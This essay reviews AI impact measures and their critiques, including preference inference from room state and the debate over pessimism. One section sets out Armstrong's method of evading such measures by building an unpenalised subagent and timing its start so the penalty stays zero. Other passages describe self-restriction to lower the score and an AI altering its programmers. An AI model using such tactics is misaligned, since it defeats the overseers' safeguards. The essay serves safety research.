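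There is a reasonable argument for using random goals to stop an agent from gaining power. Power helps with almost any goal, so the content of the goals matters less. But random goals do little to protect a photograph, because shredding it hardly changes what the robot can do.

A designer could also make the robot ignore details such as the arrangement of gravel. But the robot can't ignore everything people don't notice, because some things they can't perceive matter to them, such as an odourless poisonous gas. Krakovna's doubts about measures that don't draw on human preferences therefore seem justified for ordinary household damage. Such a measure can still be useful if it needs much less information than a full account of what people want.

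### Fixing the definition in advance

Some harms depend less on the agent's goal than others. Breaking a neighbour's vase is harmful even if the agent's owner wants the pieces for a mosaic. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* defines harm by what happens to other people. In its small simulated world, people ask for water, and the agent harms them if it fails to serve them in time or gives them poisoned water. The agent also has a separate task with its own reward.

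A learned measure rates each action from 0 to 1, taking into account whether the agent can still avoid harm afterwards. If any action scores at least 0.5, the agent may choose only among those that do. Suppose the water is poisoned and the agent has two steps left to serve someone. Continuing with the agent's own task causes no immediate harm, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so the only permitted action is to replace the water now. Since the agent compares its own rewards only among permitted actions, no reward can outweigh the restriction.

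The paper proves that this holds for any reward, provided the measure is correct and the agent can't alter it. It also proves that if an agent's objective and observations don't depend on what happens to other people, the agent learns the same behaviour however one labels harm. Information about harm therefore has to come from outside the agent's goal.

In a separate experiment with water and speech, protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the guarantee covers only worlds the designer has declared in advance. In the water world, the measure distinguishes 27 roles an action can have in a situation. These roles are not enough when two people ask at once or when water is limited. The definition works for any goal within the declared worlds, but someone has to extend it for each new kind of situation.

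### Learning what to protect from people

Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats feedback as a choice that reveals what a person wants. When someone rewards or punishes a robot, the robot works out which preferences would make that response likely. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that its owner minds broken vases. If she minds, she would punish a breakage 90% of the time, and if she doesn't, she would still punish the robot 20% of the time for other reasons. One punishment raises the probability that she minds to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 82%. The robot has to break a vase to learn this way, unless its owner can judge a simulated run or a proposed plan.

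The state of the room is also evidence of what people want, because they have usually lived in it for some time before the robot arrives. Suppose the owner, Alice, has three equally short routes across the room, and one goes over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase and picks routes at random, it survives ten crossings with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase after ten crossings therefore favours the view that she cares by about 58 to 1.

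Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived and that she usually, though not always, chose good actions. It considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and looks for the preferences θ that make s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

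The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred and stated rewards. The researchers compared this with a penalty on changed features and with relative reachability. "Partly" means that the method worked only with a small penalty weight.

| Test world | Stated reward only | Penalty on changes | Relative reachability | Preferences from the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
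| Moving toy train that the robot can break | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated reward | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions this | Pass | Partly | Partly | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, but the reward doesn't mention it | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The method had the advantage of recognising changes that Alice wanted. One battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because it could hardly distinguish this explanation from the first. That mistake did no harm in this task but might matter if she later needed a battery for a torch.

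The last row shows the method's main weakness. If the vase isn't near any route Alice would take, it survives whether or not she cares, so its condition is no evidence of her preferences. When the robot instead treated every starting position for Alice as equally likely, it considered routes that would have broken the vase and learned to avoid the vase. If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been acting, it still learns what to avoid but may conclude that she doesn't care much about apples because she picked so few. The robot also can't infer preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as the wish for oxygen in the air.

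The algorithm needed a known model of the world and hand-chosen features. It can also mistake what Alice used to do for what she wants now. A robot that infers that Alice wants apples may harvest them instead of doing the task she has set. Similarly, an intact vase counts as evidence that Alice doesn't want it broken, even though she has just asked the robot to break it for the mosaic.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice about such conflicts and ask what she wants. A question is most useful when the answer could change the plan. In the room with the vase, the straight path returned 48 and the detour 46, so learning that Alice doesn't mind a broken vase would raise the return by only 2. If there is a 5% chance that she doesn't mind, the expected gain from asking is 0.1, and the robot should take the detour without asking. For the mosaic there is no harmless alternative,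 so if the robot is unsure which vase she means, it should ask.

The robot still has to predict a side effect before it can ask about it, and Alice can't give permission on behalf of her neighbour. Frequent questions are also a burden, as the replayed office-agent runs showed. A standing answer such as "never break a vase" would mean fewer questions on later tasks, but the robot would have to ask again when Alice wanted a mosaic.

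## How a capable agent can satisfy the measure and still do damage

An agent that plans well enough may be able to keep the value of an impact measure low without limiting the damage. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* with Levinstein, worked out the best-known way to do this in 2020. The agent builds a second agent that the measure doesn't cover and leaves the work to it.

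### A second agent outside the formula

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) gives an example that uses AUP. A robot has to reach a blue button at the end of a long corridor. The corridor contains teleporters, and a robot that enters one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer gives AUP one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. If the robot is k moves from a teleporter, its attainable utility for that goal is γ^(k+1). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.73 from two moves away and 0.81 from one, so moving closer adds a penalty of 0.08 times the penalty weight. With a large enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

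Now suppose the robot has spare parts within reach. A longer post by Armstrong, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), explains how to program a second robot so that the penalty never applies:

1. The first robot assembles the second without moving closer to a teleporter. Its own quickest way to the red button is unchanged, so it incurs no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for the first few turns and to pursue the task freely after that. If the first robot headed for the red button now, the second would not affect how soon it got there, so switching on the second robot is free too.
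3. From then on, the first robot takes only no-ops. The stepwise baseline compares each no-op with itself, so the penalty is zero while the second robot enters a teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

The argument assumes that the first robot can build and program a capable helper, and that it plans well enough to see the advantage of doing so. It also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on which robot presses the button, although Armstrong replies that the second robot could carry the first one to the button. A software agent needs almost no spare parts to make a helper, because it can start another program.

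The same plan works against relative reachability with the stepwise baseline. In the room with two vases, the robot could build a helper and stand still while the helper breaks both. The plan fails with an inaction baseline that runs from the start. The vases are whole in that baseline, so the penalty at γ_r = 0.9 is 0.7 whichever robot broke them.

AUP has trouble even with that baseline. In Armstrong's second world, the red button is eight moves from the robot, and the penalty applies whenever the robot could reach it sooner. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot takes a detour of 28 moves. It could instead spend five turns building a second robot that takes the short route in nine. At γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.05 and using the second robot is worth 0.23. Using the second robot avoids the penalty because the penalty depends only on how quickly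 the first robot could reach the red button, and that robot hasn't moved. But the first robot must give up control of the second, since otherwise it could order the second onto the red button and its attainable utility would rise.

| Measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in listed features of the world | Evaded | Not evaded |
| Relative reachability | Evaded | Not evaded |
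| AUP | Evaded | Mostly evaded |

Relative reachability is less vulnerable because it penalises only losses. If the first robot gave its legs to the second, it could no longer reach anything and would incur a penalty. But relative reachability was not designed to limit power, so an agent can become very powerful under it without building anything.

### Why the repairs fall short

Counting the second robot's abilities as well is an obvious fix, but it would require the formula to specify which objects are agents and what each could do. Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could do the second robot's job in his example, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn.

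Another repair is to use rollouts, which compare simulated futures and so would include the second robot's later actions. If the simulation has the first robot follow a policy it doesn't really follow, the second robot can be programmed to behave well only when it observes that policy. If the simulated policy is the no-op, this trick fails because the simulation matches what the first robot really does. However, the comparison then works like an inaction baseline starting when the second robot was switched on, with which AUP is mostly ineffective.

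A commenter on Armstrong's post considered penalising attainable utility itself, with no comparison to the no-op. But an agent with that penalty would also have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals.

Armstrong argues more generally that these measures depend on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower its score by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disables its own steering could walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards the button. This involves no second agent, so a perfect method for detecting one would not help.

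This case rests on argument and on examples Armstrong built by hand. The AUP experiments described earlier did not test whether a trained agent would find such a plan. Turner took the argument seriously and, in a comment on Armstrong's *Appendix*, called the gap between measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

### Penalising gains in power

Turner responded by changing what the measure penalizes. He conjectured that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly because power helps an agent achieve them. If so, an agent with no reason to gain power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe. In a comment on Matthew Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he described the aim as making paperclips while incurring a penalty for becoming more or less able to make paperclips.

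In 2020 he proposed a formula that replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal and penalises only gains:

λ · max(E[V\*(s′) | a] − E[V\*(s′) | ∅], 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

The numerator is how much more the agent could earn later after action a than after the no-op. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Suppose a factory robot can expect to make 10 paperclips in total if it acts now and 9 if it waits a step. Making one paperclip now leaves 9 for later, the same as waiting, so there is no penalty. Upgrading the machine makes nothing now but leaves 9.9 for later, so the penalty is 0.9λ.

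Using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal removes one loophole. If the two goals were separate, the agent could become much better at its own task while its score on the auxiliary goal stayed the same.

Armstrong found a way around this formula too. Suppose the second agent will be ready at step N if the first builds it without pausing. The first programs the second to waste one turn if it is finished on time, and to start at once if it is finished a turn late. Building and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected return, so the numerator is zero throughout. Once the second agent is running, the first takes no-ops and incurs no further penalty. Turner largely accepted this, but thought a better design might remove the incentive.

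Other critics doubted that the formula measured power at all. Krakovna imagined an AI rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at its task, so the formula would penalize it for reading them. The formula would not penalize it for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that would not make it better at designing viruses. She also expected the formula to do badly in SafeLife, where the damage has little to do with power. Turner agreed about SafeLife, but said he had designed the formula for superintelligent systems, where he thought power-seeking might be the main danger.

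Rohin Shah, who led the work on inferring preferences from the state of a room, questioned whether the idea was clear enough to formalise. Turner had compared it to a manager who asks for paperclips but forbids any increase in production capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a broken machine or making the workers stay longer would count as an increase. He suspected that optimising for a goal without becoming more able to optimise for it would just mean being short-sighted.

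Krakovna's example seems decisive against using this formula alone, because the formula allows a catastrophe that involves no gain in power. It also has little experimental support, since Turner reported testing it only in the off-switch world.

### How the world is described

Every measure also depends on which differences count. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases two tonnes of poison a day, and another releases three tonnes of oxygen. If both make the same amount of product, the AI chooses the reaction that releases poison. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still prefers the poison if it is low.

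Making the state description more detailed can create impact where there was none. If the state records only whether a vase is present, repainting the vase doesn't change the state. If it also records the colour, a random auxiliary goal may give more reward for green vases than blue ones, and repainting then incurs a penalty. Krakovna concluded that AUP gives stable answers only if the designer starts from the coarsest description that still separates every pair of outcomes with different true rewards. The same holds for a version of relative reachability that uses sets of states. But to find that description, the designer would already need to know a good deal about the true reward.

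Turner thought AUP was less exposed to this problem than relative reachability, because its goals can refer to the agent's observations instead of the state of the world. If the goals are random ones about pixel colours, painting a wall yellow hardly affects the agent's ability to achieve them, because it can look elsewhere. But by the same reasoning, breaking a vase would hardly affect that ability either. Turner and colleagues did reduce damage in SafeLife with a goal learned from observations, although the reduction varied a lot with the goal and the task.

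### Effects that nobody can foresee

Some consequences are impossible to predict, however intelligent the agent. The research group AI Impacts notes that chaos theory can prove this for certain events. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity itself in about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten days.

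Krakovna describes the resulting dilemma in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), a discussion that Turner started on the forum LessWrong. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born. If such effects count, every action has a large impact, but if they don't, the agent may have an incentive to cause them deliberately. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related problem "chaotic permissiveness" in *Low impact*, a page on the website Arbital. If any action will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, the agent might as well rearrange it to suit its goal.

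Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities avoid part of this problem, since an effect that the agent can't predict doesn't shift them. But the protection weakens as the agent gets better at prediction, because more of its effects count. Lindner and colleagues expect the most capable predictors to have the strongest incentive to do nothing. They argue against limiting an agent's foresight, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects. Describing the world more coarsely only partly helps, since chaos also changes large-scale features such as the weather. The deviation measure would have to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane, which again requires a judgement about what is bad.

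These arguments rest on well-established physics, but their force against a working agent is untested.

### Small changes by many agents

Measures that compare one agent's actions with its own inaction can miss harm that many agents cause together. Suppose 1,000 farm robots each release one unit of fertiliser into a lake, and the fish die if the total exceeds 500. A robot loses 0.1 in reward if it holds back, and its designer has set a penalty of 100 for causing the fish to die. When the other 999 robots release fertiliser, the fish die even if this robot does nothing, so its penalty is zero. The same is true of every other robot, so they all release fertiliser and the fish die. Saving the fish would have required 500 robots to hold back, which would have reduced their combined reward by 50.

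This is the pre-emption problem again, with a thousand causes instead of two. A limit of one unit per robot would not help, since no robot exceeds it. A baseline in which all the robots are off would not help either, because each robot would incur the full penalty of 100 and could not reduce it if it alone held back. A designer who controls all the robots could evaluate one policy for the whole group, but this isn't possible if the robots belong to competing farms.

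Armstrong and Levinstein used the same effect on purpose in their asteroid example, where each AI's contribution counted as small but the two together deflected the asteroid. Two agents could cause damage the same way.

*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, the version of the LessWrong question on Turner's website, quotes a broader form of this worry from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects AI to make the world change faster and faster until people can no longer steer it, without any one system having an unexpectedly large effect. He asks in what sense such an outcome involves more impact than the intended one. His argument rests on a forecast, while the lake example is only a calculation, though one that requires no unusual assumptions about how capable the agents are.

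### Agents that do too little

The opposite failure has the most experimental support. In SafeLife, even a small penalty on changed cells kept agents from finishing most navigation levels, and AUP agents stopped moving at high penalty weights.

In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Shah argues that it is hard for any measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful things. A penalty large enough to forbid every action would meet only the first two conditions.

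Turner proposes gradually lowering the penalty's weight, λ, from a large starting value. This works if catastrophic plans incur a much larger penalty than reasonable ones. Suppose a reasonable plan gives a reward of 0.2 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan gives a reward of 1 with an impact of 10. The reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing when λ falls below 0.2, and the catastrophic plan becomes the best choice only when λ falls below about 0.09, so the designer reaches the safe range first. If the catastrophic plan had an impact of only 4, it would become better than doing nothing when λ fell below 0.25, before the reasonable plan did.

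Lindner and colleagues share Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that a designer may skip the safe range. In the first case, going from 0.25 to 0.05 would take the agent straight from inaction to catastrophe. The evasions described above also threaten this method, because an agent that hides its impact makes the catastrophic plan appear to have little impact.

A restricted agent may also let preventable harm happen. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of an AI that leaves a vase alone, and the vase later injures someone. The injury also happens in an inaction baseline, so an AI measured against one has no reason to move the vase. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have a reason not to use it.

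A strict measure of side effects doesn't guarantee a passive agent. Yudkowsky describes an AI that alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if the AI had done nothing.

### The case for pessimism and the reply

Several researchers doubted that impact measures would help with the main problems of AI alignment. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner because he valued how Turner did research, but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much progress on those problems. In the LessWrong discussion, the podcast host Daniel Filan suspected that a usable measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Getting that description might take as much human input as teaching the AI what people value, in which case the measure would be unnecessary. A contributor called Vaniver argued similarly that impact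 measures don't split alignment into smaller problems that researchers could solve separately.

Wei Dai, another contributor, objected that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes. An AI that was safe only because of AUP could still do lesser damage, so people could not use it for ordinary purposes such as inventing a better gadget. They would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction, where lesser damage might be worth accepting.

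Barnett replied in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* (2019) that impact measures are meant to prevent catastrophic actions, and suggested that some critics fault them for failing at other things. This is a good answer to Vaniver, since a safeguard can be useful without making the rest of the problem easier. It doesn't answer Armstrong, whose second agent defeats the measure at the task Barnett describes.

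Krakovna shares many of the critics' concerns but probably gives the strongest defence. She thinks a measure can depend on human values as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them, and she cites Reward Learning by Simulating the Past as an example that needs no human input. This answers Filan's objection if the measure needs much less information than the full account, which researchers can test. She also recommends trying the measures in larger environments to find out whether irrelevant details and chaotic effects make them unworkable.

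Turner defended AUP by arguing that critics had repeatedly declared it doomed, but each problem had turned out to be a fixable design choice. He expected the next one to be fixable too. Armstrong replied that people had also repeatedly claimed that an impact measure would work, and each time he had found a way to break it.
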